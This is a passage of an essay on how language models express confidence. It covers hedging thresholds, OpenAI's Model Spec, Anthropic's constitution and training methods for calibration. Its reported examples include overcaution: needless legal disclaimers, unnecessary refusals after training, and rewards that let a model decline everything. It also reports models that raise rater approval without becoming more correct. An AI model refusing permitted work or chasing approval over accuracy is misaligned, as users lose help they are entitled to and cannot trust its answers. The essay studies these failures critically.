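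The essay presents no data, and this claim is too strong if taken literally. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the quality ratings given by a separate group of crowdworkers, although much less than refusals did. Ordinary preference training also made Llama 3 8B considerably more accurate at mathematics. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that truth affects the reward as far as raters can recognise it. Wen and colleagues' results fit this narrower claim, because approval rose without correctness on tasks where people had trouble spotting errors.

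Kalai and colleagues' explanation applies even when graders care about the truth. A mathematics test gives points only for right answers, so a guess is worth more than "I don't know". The two explanations suggest different remedies. If raters overlook errors, a developer can pay for more careful fact-checking. But even with perfect fact-checking, guessing would remain the better strategy unless the scoring also gave credit for declining to answer or penalised wrong answers.

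### When training produces too much caution

Preference training doesn't always make models assertive. Six of the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, the smaller models in their families, used more hedges than strengtheners. Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores, sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of perceived quality. The two models differed in too many ways to tell which part of their training caused this, but Command 52B's ratings show that people can like an answer that doesn't sound especially sure.

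Some training may have made models too cautious. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B how to make sloe gin, without any instruction about tone, it warned that this might be illegal in some places and advised against trying it without proper knowledge. This disclaimer didn't express doubt about the recipe, and it didn't help someone who wanted to make the gin. The model's standard prompt told it to avoid dangerous or illegal content, so training may not be the only cause.

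Rewards for admitting uncertainty can also make a model decline too many questions. Under the altered reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model could earn full marks by declining every question. A developer can limit this by making "I don't know" worth less than a right answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer nothing and "I don't know" r points, answering earns more on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above r. At r = 0.2, the model should still answer when it has a 25% chance of being right. At r = 0.8, it should decline even when it has a 75% chance.

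*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

Too much caution may do less lasting damage to users than too much confidence. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an assistant that expressed its certainty in words. In the first 20 rounds, the assistant sounded sure of five wrong answers for one group of 25 people and hedged five right answers for another group of 25. Its wording matched its accuracy in all the other rounds.

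| | Misplaced confidence | Misplaced hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions while the wording was misleading | 76% | 66% |
| Good decisions once it was reliable | 86% | 98% |

The misplaced hedges did more harm at first, but participants recovered almost completely. After misplaced confidence, they kept making more mistakes even though the assistant had become reliable. But they learned the outcome of every decision, which chatbot users seldom do.

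## How can a posture be specified?

A developer can specify a posture by writing down when a model should sound sure, hedge, ask or decline to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published long documents that do this in general terms. A rule such as "express uncertainty" does not specify how unsure a model must be before it hedges. The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the user and whether she can check the answer.

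### OpenAI's Model Spec

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary, records that the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the model's default behaviours. That version also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is asked a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

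Later versions give each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels. It uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business, by saying so |
| User | The user or the business, by saying so |
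| Guideline | The user or the business, by saying so or through context |

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec put its rules on posture at the weakest level. Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" were guidelines, while "Do not lie" was a user-level rule. Context alone can override a guideline, so it can remove a hedge. In the Spec's own example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Someone who asks for a one-line slogan might likewise permit the model to leave out its caveats. But context alone would not permit the model to write "I've checked, and this is definitely the right pump" if it hadn't checked, because that would be a lie.

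The 2025 Spec's guideline on clarifying questions is meant to reduce the risk that the model pursues the wrong goal, such as deleting every file when the user asked it to clean up her desktop. Its guideline on expressing uncertainty is meant to limit the damage when the model understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates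 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer.

Hedges involve both honesty and style, so separating the two needs care. If a user prefers brief answers, a model can reasonably shorten "I'm not completely sure, but I think it's the 15-60 pump" to "Probably the 15-60", but it should not shorten it to "The 15-60", because that removes the doubt.

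The new Spec treats opinions similarly. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have described themselves as committed Democrats and ask about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give them the arguments on both sides unless they have explicitly requested a partisan view.

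In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He says user-level rules still need an explicit override and guidelines remain weak defaults. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. For posture, the hard cases are those where a small change in the model's confidence or the stakes should change the response.

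### Assumptions and questions

A model that lacks information can ask for it or make an assumption. The new Spec allows assumptions that the user can see and correct. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the example of a user who wants to compare job offers and has previously told the model that she values predictable hours. The model can use this preference if it tells her and lets her change it.

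Clubic describes two examples of when a model should question a user's request. A user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he then wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing, because his earlier instruction was evidently not about them.

OpenAI's advice to businesses that use GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, offers a more general test. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes substantially, it is blocked or the user has to make a decision. It should also check before doing anything destructive or irreversible.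 The guide describes a tool that lets the model ask a question while it continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking causes less delay.

Reversibility is a useful test because the model can apply it without estimating how likely its assumption is to be right. If the model drafts a letter in the wrong tone, the user loses a minute. If it orders a part for the wrong boiler, she may have to pay to return it.

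### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes calibration part of honesty. It says Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official body, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Adding a needless hedge therefore breaks the rule, as does leaving out a necessary one. The constitution also lists needless caveats as a form of excessive caution. It does not absolutely prohibit dishonesty, but Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule.

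The constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate someone. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Suppose someone plainly wants a new boiler, but Claude thinks repairing the old one would be much better value. Answering "It depends on your budget" to avoid disappointing them would be cowardice, but the same answer would be acceptable if the decision really did depend on their budget.

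The wording alone can't show which of these has happened, so the ban is hard to enforce by reading single answers. A developer could ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who has revealed what she hopes to hear. If the second answer is vaguer but the model's internal confidence is unchanged, the user's wishes probably caused the vagueness.

Claude can be direct without volunteering an opinion on everything. On divisive political questions, the constitution recommends the reticence of a professional who deals with the public, and Claude can decline to share a view. If Claude openly declines to take sides, the user knows that it is withholding a view, whereas a vague answer may leave her thinking that the arguments are evenly balanced.

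The two companies also differ in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. Rules with levels of authority make it easier to predict whether an instruction will remove a hedge. A trait such as honesty can apply in situations that no rule covers, but people may disagree about what it requires. Neither method guarantees that models will behave as specified. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models from six developers against such documents, found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

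### From a ranking to a rule

OpenAI's 2024 ranking orders the five outcomes from best to worst but doesn't specify how much better each one is than the next. A developer needs that information to decide when a model should assert, hedge or decline.

Suppose a boiler owner asks a chatbot which replacement pump to order. The right answer saves her £10 worth of time, and ordering the wrong pump costs her £12. She accepts unhedged answers without checking them and checks hedged ones in the manual, which takes £3 worth of time and always reveals the truth.

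| Outcome | What she does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right (CR) | Orders the right pump | £10 |
| Hedged and right (HR) | Checks, then orders the right pump | £7 |
| No answer (N) | Nothing | £0 |
| Hedged and wrong (HW) | Checks and finds the mistake | −£3 |
| Confident and wrong (CW) | Orders the wrong pump | −£12 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average values are:

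Plain answer: p × CR + (1 − p) × CW

Hedged answer: p × HR + (1 − p) × HW

No answer: N

Setting each pair equal and solving for p gives the two points at which the best response changes.

Hedge instead of declining if p > (N − HW) ÷ (HR − HW)

Assert instead of hedging if p > (HW − CW) ÷ [(HW − CW) + (CR − HR)]

For the pump, these are:

Hedge instead of declining: 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Assert instead of hedging: 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 75%

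The chatbot should therefore decline below 30%, hedge between 30% and 75%, and answer plainly above 75%. At 80%, a plain answer is worth slightly more on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = £5.60) than a hedged one (0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = £5.00).

If the wrong pump would damage the boiler and cost £120, a plain answer at 80% confidence loses 0.2 × 120 − 0.8 × 10 = £16 on average, while a hedged answer is still worth £5. The confidence the chatbot needs to answer without hedging rises to 117 ÷ 120, or 97.5%. It should still decline below 30%, because the owner will catch a hedged mistake before it does any damage.

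The result changes if she can't check. Suppose she has lost the manual, and follows a hedged answer half the time and otherwise does nothing. A hedged answer is then worth half as much as a plain one, whatever the probability, so hedging is never the best choice. If the plain answer would help her on average, hedging loses half the benefit, and if it would harm her, hedging avoids only half the harm, while declining avoids all of it.

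| Situation | Decline | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She checks hedged answers; a mistake costs £12 | Below 30% | 30–75% | Above 75% |
| She checks hedged answers; a mistake costs £120 | Below 30% | 30–97.5% | Above 97.5% |
| She can't check; a mistake costs £12 | Below 55% | Never | Above 55% |
| She can't check; a mistake costs £120 | Below 92% | Never | Above 92% |

All four rows rank the outcomes in the same order but call for very different postures, so a ranking can't serve as a rule without estimates of how good or bad each outcome is. A hedge can be the best choice only if it reduces the harm of wrong answers by a larger share than it reduces the value of right ones. It does this when it leads users to check the answer, but not when it lowers their trust in general and they follow right and wrong answers equally less often.

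Real users fall between the two situations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people reported searching the web for only about a third of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. A developer would need to measure how users respond to hedges before setting the thresholds. The developer could also improve the outcome by adding a way to check the answer, such as "the model number is on the label under the old pump".

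The probability also has to be the measured share of right answers, because a model's internal confidence may be too high. Suppose only 60% of the answers a model rates at 80% are right. The plain answer about the pump is then worth £1.20 on average and the hedged one £3.00, so a model that relied on its 80% rating would answer plainly when it should hedge.

The ranking leaves out clarifying questions, but the same method can be used to value them. Suppose two versions of the boiler are equally common and each takes a different pump. A hedged guess is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = £2. If the model asks the owner which version she has, at a cost of £1 of her time, and then gives the right answer, the result is worth £9. If she doesn't know, the question only wastes £1. A model should therefore ask when the user is likely to know something that would change the answer. The benefit will be smaller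 if the question makes the user check the final answer less carefully, as happened in the experiment on everyday decisions.

### What users can set for themselves

These calculations depend on what the user stands to lose, but she has few ways to tell a chatbot that. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a framework that draws on the philosophy of knowledge. It identifies ten challenges in passing on information, including judging the quality of evidence and deciding how far to rely on someone else's word. The framework is meant to give users and developers a common vocabulary for preferences such as "express appropriate uncertainty" or "include multiple perspectives".

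The researchers first analysed custom prompts that people had shared in online communities. Users had developed elaborate workarounds for all ten challenges, and they copied prompts from people they trusted without evidence that the prompts worked. The researchers then compared the framework with the documented policies and product features of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had dealt with some of the challenges, but neither gave users an adequate way to specify these preferences, a clear explanation of how its systems applied them, or a tool to confirm that a model had followed them.

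The second part of the study relied on documents, so it can't show how well the models followed users' stated preferences. People who share prompts online also probably care more than most about how a chatbot presents information. Still, it is a serious problem for posture that users can't verify that a model followed their preferences. A user can write "tell me when you're less than 80% sure", but if an answer comes without a warning, she can't tell whether the model was at least 80% sure or ignored the instruction.

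ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's release notes, but neither warmth nor emoji use determines whether a doubtful answer gets a hedge. Developers could let users set a posture by asking them questions such as "Should I give you my best guess when I'm unsure?" or "How much trouble would a mistake cause?" and translating the replies into thresholds.

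The October 2026 Spec relies more on what the model can learn from context. This saves users from filling in settings, but it makes mistaken assumptions harder to notice. The job-offer example addresses this problem by making the assumption visible. A model could do the same for posture, for instance by writing, "You've asked for quick answers, so I'm giving you my best guess."

### Who should choose the posture?

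The developer, the business that deploys the model and the user each have a claim to choose.

The developer can measure how often answers at a given level of confidence are right, which a user with a few dozen conversations can't do. A common default also lets people learn what a model's "probably" means and use that knowledge across products. The 2025 Spec gives predictability as a reason for having defaults, since a model that worked out its style from general principles each time would behave less consistently.

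Some evidence suggests that the public accepts OpenAI's defaults. In August 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings of possible answers with those of a model told to apply the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average, and agreement was high on the principle of expressing uncertainty. But OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. People can also agree that a model should express uncertainty but disagree about how unsure it should be before it does.

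Developers may also choose a posture for commercial reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. Both changes could match the model's wording more closely to its accuracy. But OpenAI described them in the release note as improvements in conversational flow, and users may also complain about caveats that protect them.

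A business often knows the stakes better than the model's developer. A hospital can tell the model that its answers concern drug doses, and the maker of a quiz game can tell it that nothing depends on the answer. OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude, partly because it expects businesses that restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends a chain of command in which the model doesn't judge instructions by its own view of what is good for society.

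Competition protects users less from overconfident chatbots than from restrictive ones, because customers notice when a chatbot refuses to help but often don't find out that it was too sure of itself. A shop that sells boilers might gain from a chatbot that recommends replacement without hedges, and the customers who didn't need a new boiler might never know. Under the levels in the February 2025 Spec, the shop could have removed the hedges easily. Even the rule against lying was at user level, so an explicit instruction could in principle have overridden it, although businesses also have to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses give Claude a persona and restrict its topics, but doesn't let them turn off its honesty towards users.

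The user is the person most affected by a mistake and knows best how serious it would be. A mechanic who can test a pump in a minute may want to hear every guess, while someone with no heating and no tools may want only answers that are very likely to be right. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec would have the model warn people about consequences they have overlooked without substituting its own judgement for theirs. But people don't always choose a posture that helps them. They tend to like agreement and confident wording, and someone who asks for "no hedging" may not realise that this also removes warnings about doubtful answers.

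The threshold calculation suggests a way to divide the choice among the developer, the business and the user. The developer should control the relationship between wording and accuracy, because "I'm sure" becomes useless if a business or user can attach it to a guess. The user should be able to set how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The business should supply sensible starting values and, in areas such as medicine, limit how little caution a user can request. Length, warmth and the choice between percentages and words can be left entirely to the user. Someone who wants no hedges could get plain answers above the threshold and a short "I don't know" below it.

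### When stated uncertainty becomes a formula

Claude's descriptions of its own experience show how a model can follow an instruction about its posture literally without achieving the instruction's purpose. In its published instructions for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told Claude to treat questions about its consciousness as open, and not to claim definitely that it has or lacks experiences. This is a reasonable way to apply calibration, since nobody knows the answer.

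The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's safety report on the model, includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Eleos found that Claude readily used the language of feelings but insisted on qualifying it, and that its default position was uncertainty. Yet simple changes to the prompt could switch it from describing itself as just an AI model to giving detailed accounts of an inner life.

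A model can reasonably express the same doubt about its consciousness in every conversation if the evidence is equally poor each time. But Claude's position changed dramatically when the prompt changed, even though the evidence hadn't. Its hedges apparently reflected a way of talking about the subject rather than a stable estimate.

Eleos warned against treating such statements as good evidence about Claude's welfare, because training shapes what the model says about itself. A better instruction might ask for the reasons behind the doubt. For example, Claude could explain that it learned from human descriptions of experience, so it might produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences. Users can assess that explanation, and developers can test whether the model keeps to it when the prompt changes.

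### A sample specification

The sample below is for a chatbot that advises people on home repairs. Its thresholds come from the pump example, so a real developer would need to replace them with figures based on users' actual costs and behaviour. Each rule is specific enough to test for compliance, as OpenAI does for its own Spec with the suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

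1. Wording: Answer plainly if at least 75% of answers given with similar confidence were right in testing. Between 30% and 75%, give your best answer with one hedge, name the part you doubt and explain how to check it. Below 30%, say that you don't know and suggest where to find out. Write "I'm not sure" if you lack the knowledge and "experts disagree" if they do. Don't attach a general disclaimer to every answer.

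2. Questions: Ask a question if the user probably knows the answer and it would change your advice. Ask one question at a time. If a wrong assumption would be easy to correct, state the assumption and continue. Before giving a recommendation, check it against everything the user said she needed, including the parts you asked about.

3. Commitment: If the user asks what she should do, recommend one option, give the main reason and mention any fact that would change your mind. If she asks what the options are or what experts think, report them without choosing for her.

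4. Objections: Reconsider if the user offers a new fact or a better argument, or is likely to know more than you do, as she will about noises from her own boiler. If you change your answer, say what changed your mind. If she only repeats her view or expresses annoyance, keep your answer and explain it once more. Don't become vaguer to end the disagreement.

5. Stakes: If a mistake could cost more than £100, answer plainly only above 97.5%, and get the user's agreement before ordering or booking anything. If she can't check a hedged answer and a mistake would be expensive, tell her to consult an engineer instead of offering a guess. If there is any sign of a gas leak or carbon monoxide, hedge the diagnosis if necessary but never the precaution: "I can't tell whether gas is leaking. Leave the house now and call the gas emergency line from outside."

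6. Changes: Users can ask for shorter answers, percentages instead of words, or no guesses at all. The business can raise the thresholds for plain answers but can't lower them. Nobody can instruct you to sound sure of an answer that falls below the threshold.

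## How can a chosen posture be trained and tested?

A developer with a written specification can put it in the model's instructions, train the model to follow it, rewrite the model's answers to match it before users see them, or adjust the model's internal activations during generation. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on short factual questions, so a developer still has to test the result in its own product.

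### Instructions

An instruction such as "say when you're unsure" takes little effort and works with any model, but it tends to add hedges without putting them in the right places. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 13B, an open model, factual questions with and without a request to express uncertainty. The request raised its faithfulness score only from 0.52 to 0.58, still close to the 0.5 of a model that always sounds certain. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model named Woody Allen without hedging, then added that it was uncertain whether he had shared the credit, which the user hadn't asked about.

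Liu and colleagues compared several prompts and found that the best wording also differs from model to model. An instruction that suits one model may therefore work less well on its successor. Other parts of the prompt can interfere too. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) left roles such as "expert" out of their prompts because they had noticed that the role affected the confidence a model stated. So a business that tells its chatbot to act as a senior heating engineer may change the chatbot's posture by accident.

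Some models respond well to a single sentence in the prompt, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Tao and colleagues' test, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Rewriting the answer

If a business can't retrain a model, it can have software edit the model's answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026) describes a method that works out how confident an answer should sound and then rewrites it to match.

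In the version that worked best, the software asks the model the same question 20 times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates what share belong to the largest group. This share may be a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right, so the software corrects it with a curve fitted to questions with known answers:

Corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

Here logit(x) is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), σ is its inverse, and w and b come from the fitting. If w is 1 and b is −1, for example, 90% becomes 77% and 60% becomes 36%. The software then picks five hedges from a list, choosing those whose recorded certainty is closest to the corrected figure. A second language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

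The researchers tested this on five open models. On average, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. The method clearly outperformed an instruction to hedge. The second model's wording followed the corrected confidence less closely when it had to choose its own hedges instead of using the list. Curves fitted to one set of questions still reduced the error on the other sets by 30% to 62%.

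Three small language models, not people, judged how certain the rewritten answers sounded in these tests. The same three models had scored the hedges in the list, so the results partly show that the second model used the hedges it was given. The researchers compared the three judges with human ratings from an earlier study, but people might still respond differently to a full answer.

The correction also can't fix a bad ranking. If the model repeats a wrong answer more consistently than a right one, the wrong answer will still sound more certain after rewriting. The compute needed to generate 20 answers to every question is another reason to train the model to hedge by itself.

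### Fine-tuning on the model's own doubt

Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses repeated answers only to prepare the training data. It has five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. For each claim, calculate the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge for that share from a fixed table, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% and "certain" for above 90%.
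5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA and skipped the second step, because nearly all the answers contained a single claim. They then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. If six of the ten answers name Woody Allen, each of the six agrees with five of the other nine (56%), so six training examples say that Allen is "likely" to be the director. The answers keep their original frequencies, so the model should learn to add hedges without changing how often it gives each answer.

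The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B on PopQA.

| | Faithfulness | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No request for uncertainty | 0.52 | 23.6% |
| Request for uncertainty | 0.58 | 24.9% |
| Fine-tuned, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuned, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.78 | 21.9% |

Faithfulness improved by similar amounts on two other question sets, where accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. A different table of hedges worked just as well. Preparing the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

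The score doesn't reflect a problem with the wording. In the table, "impossible" means confidence of 10% or less, so the label applies to an answer that the model gives only once in ten attempts. After training with hedges worked into the sentence, 34% of the model's answers used "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader could take this as a firm statement that Michell did not direct the film, when the model was only guessing. GPT-5 used the same table to score the answers, so the test couldn't detect this misunderstanding. The sample specification for home repairs sets a 30% threshold, so a chatbot following it would say that it didn't know.

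The training also labels a wrong answer "certain" if the model gives it in all ten attempts. A developer who has some questions with known answers could reduce this problem by using them to correct the confidence figures before choosing the hedges, as the rewriting method does.

### Fine-tuning on a listener's reaction

Hedges, added detail and an authoritative tone all affect how sure an answer sounds, but a table of hedges covers only the first. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trained a model (the speaker) according to how a second model (the listener) reacted to its whole answer.

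They generated ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions with Mistral 7B. The software deleted the actual answer from each text, so that the listener had to go by how the rest sounded, and the listener gave a probability of accepting it. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above the median. They then ranked the outcomes:

- Best: a right answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong one that it rejected
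- Next: a right answer that the listener rejected
- Worst: a wrong answer that the listener accepted

Pairs of answers with different ranks became training data for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair.

After training, the listener's reactions separated Mistral 7B's right answers from its wrong ones much better, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.74. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 0.58, so including the listener's reactions in training improved the separation beyond what rewarding correctness alone achieved.

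Five people also judged the model's answers to trivia questions, excluding questions whose answers they already knew. Before the model was trained, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers and 31 of 37 right ones. After training, they accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers and 30 of 37 right ones. This is the best result for users among these training methods, because acceptance of wrong answers fell sharply while acceptance of right ones hardly changed. But the sample was very small, and some of the fall may have occurred because the model declined more questions, leaving no answer to accept. In the larger automated test, the share of questions it declined rose from 1% to 25%.

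Some of those refusals were unnecessary. The original model correctly named "Upside Down" as a hit from a Diana Ross album, but the trained one replied that it wasn't familiar with her work. The training also made some confident answers rude. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave the right answer with 100% confidence and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener had no reason to penalize rudeness, so the training didn't discourage it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting.

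### Rewards for honest confidence

The usual reward for right answers takes no account of how confident the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that the stated confidence matters:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier penalty, a standard way to score forecasts.

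To see which confidence pays best, let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, so on average it is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence. The rest, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the penalty is smallest when the model states the true probability. Subtracting the penalty from p, the average number of points for being right, gives:

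Expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Overstating confidence by 30 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 30 points. The formula also doesn't reward giving a bad answer just to be sure about it. When stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p², so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

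Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead use a logarithmic reward of ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The average reward is p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). Its slope is p ÷ q − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so honest reporting again earns the highest average reward. The logarithmic reward penalizes near-certain errors more sharply than the Brier score does. As stated confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

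The logarithmic reward would favor absurd answers if the model could also choose its answer. A sensible answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with honest confidence, earns 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4), or about −0.67, on average. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Adding a point for correctness raises the sensible answer's average only to about −0.07, which is still lower. Damani and colleagues cite this flaw as a reason to use a bounded score, such as the Brier score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid it by having the model answer first and then training only the confidence figure that follows.

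The next table gives the main results. It compares Qwen2.5 7B trained with the ordinary reward to the same model trained with the Brier reward, and Llama 3 8B before and after training with the logarithmic reward.

| Reward and test | Calibration error | Separation (AUROC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, same kind of questions | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Brier, six other question sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
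| Logarithmic, trivia (as in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Logarithmic, medical exam | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| Logarithmic, common sense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

Both rewards improved separation as well as calibration error, so the models learned something about which answers to doubt. Leng and colleagues' remedies left calibration errors above 0.3 in the same trivia test. But the gains from both rewards shrank on unfamiliar questions. After training on trivia, Llama 3 8B was no better calibrated on common-sense questions than before.

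These methods need questions with checkable answers, so they work better for questions about pump models than for advice on whether to move house. They also train only the stated confidence number, not the sentences around it. A response could contain three paragraphs firmly recommending a pump and then state 40% confidence, and the earlier experiments suggest that long explanations raise people's confidence whether or not the answer is right. A developer would still have to turn the number into suitable wording.

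The stakes should affect only that later step. If the reward made the model state lower confidence whenever a mistake would have serious consequences, its stated confidence would no longer show how likely the answer was to be right.

### Steering the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that shifting the activations along a single direction could control how much doubt a model expressed.

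To find the direction, they collected questions that a model answered with a lot of expressed doubt and questions that it answered with little. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Then, while the model wrote, they changed its activations:

New activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α made the model express more doubt and a negative α made it express less. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

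How much doubt the models expressed was only moderately related to how much their repeated answers disagreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation averaged 0.34 across the three sets. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the model to express more doubt when its answers disagreed more, which raised the correlation to 0.55. Outcomes per 100 questions changed as follows.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
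|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48.5 → 46.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4 → 22.3 | 46.9 → 29.1 |
| Other wrong answers | 0 → 3.4 | 0 → 6.3 |
| Refusals | 19.1 → 27.9 | 7.8 → 21.2 |

Steering reduced confident errors by about a third, but it also lost about two right answers in 100. Refusals rose far more than hedged wrong answers did. The researchers' measure counts a refusal as a very high degree of doubt, so the direction seems to combine hedging with declining to answer. That is a drawback if the specification asks for a hedged best guess. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which businesses that use a commercial model through its developer's service usually don't have.

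Assertiveness may involve more than one direction in a model's activations. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained a small Llama model to predict human ratings of how assertive 645 texts were. The model's activations for the 25 most assertive texts formed two groups. They used ChatGPT's summaries to help label one group emotional and the other logical, meaning that its texts relied on evidence and statistics. Removing the emotional direction made predictions worse for most kinds of text, while removing the logical one mainly affected the logical texts.

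If this holds more widely, a model that stops using emphatic language could still sound certain because it cites figures. However, the evidence comes from only 25 texts and one model with a billion parameters. Tsujimura and Tagade also measured how well the model predicted people's ratings, not how assertively it wrote or whether the texts were true. Their result doesn't conflict with the single direction Ji and colleagues found, which came from short answers with little room for argument or emotion.

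### Why a change of tone can make calibration worse

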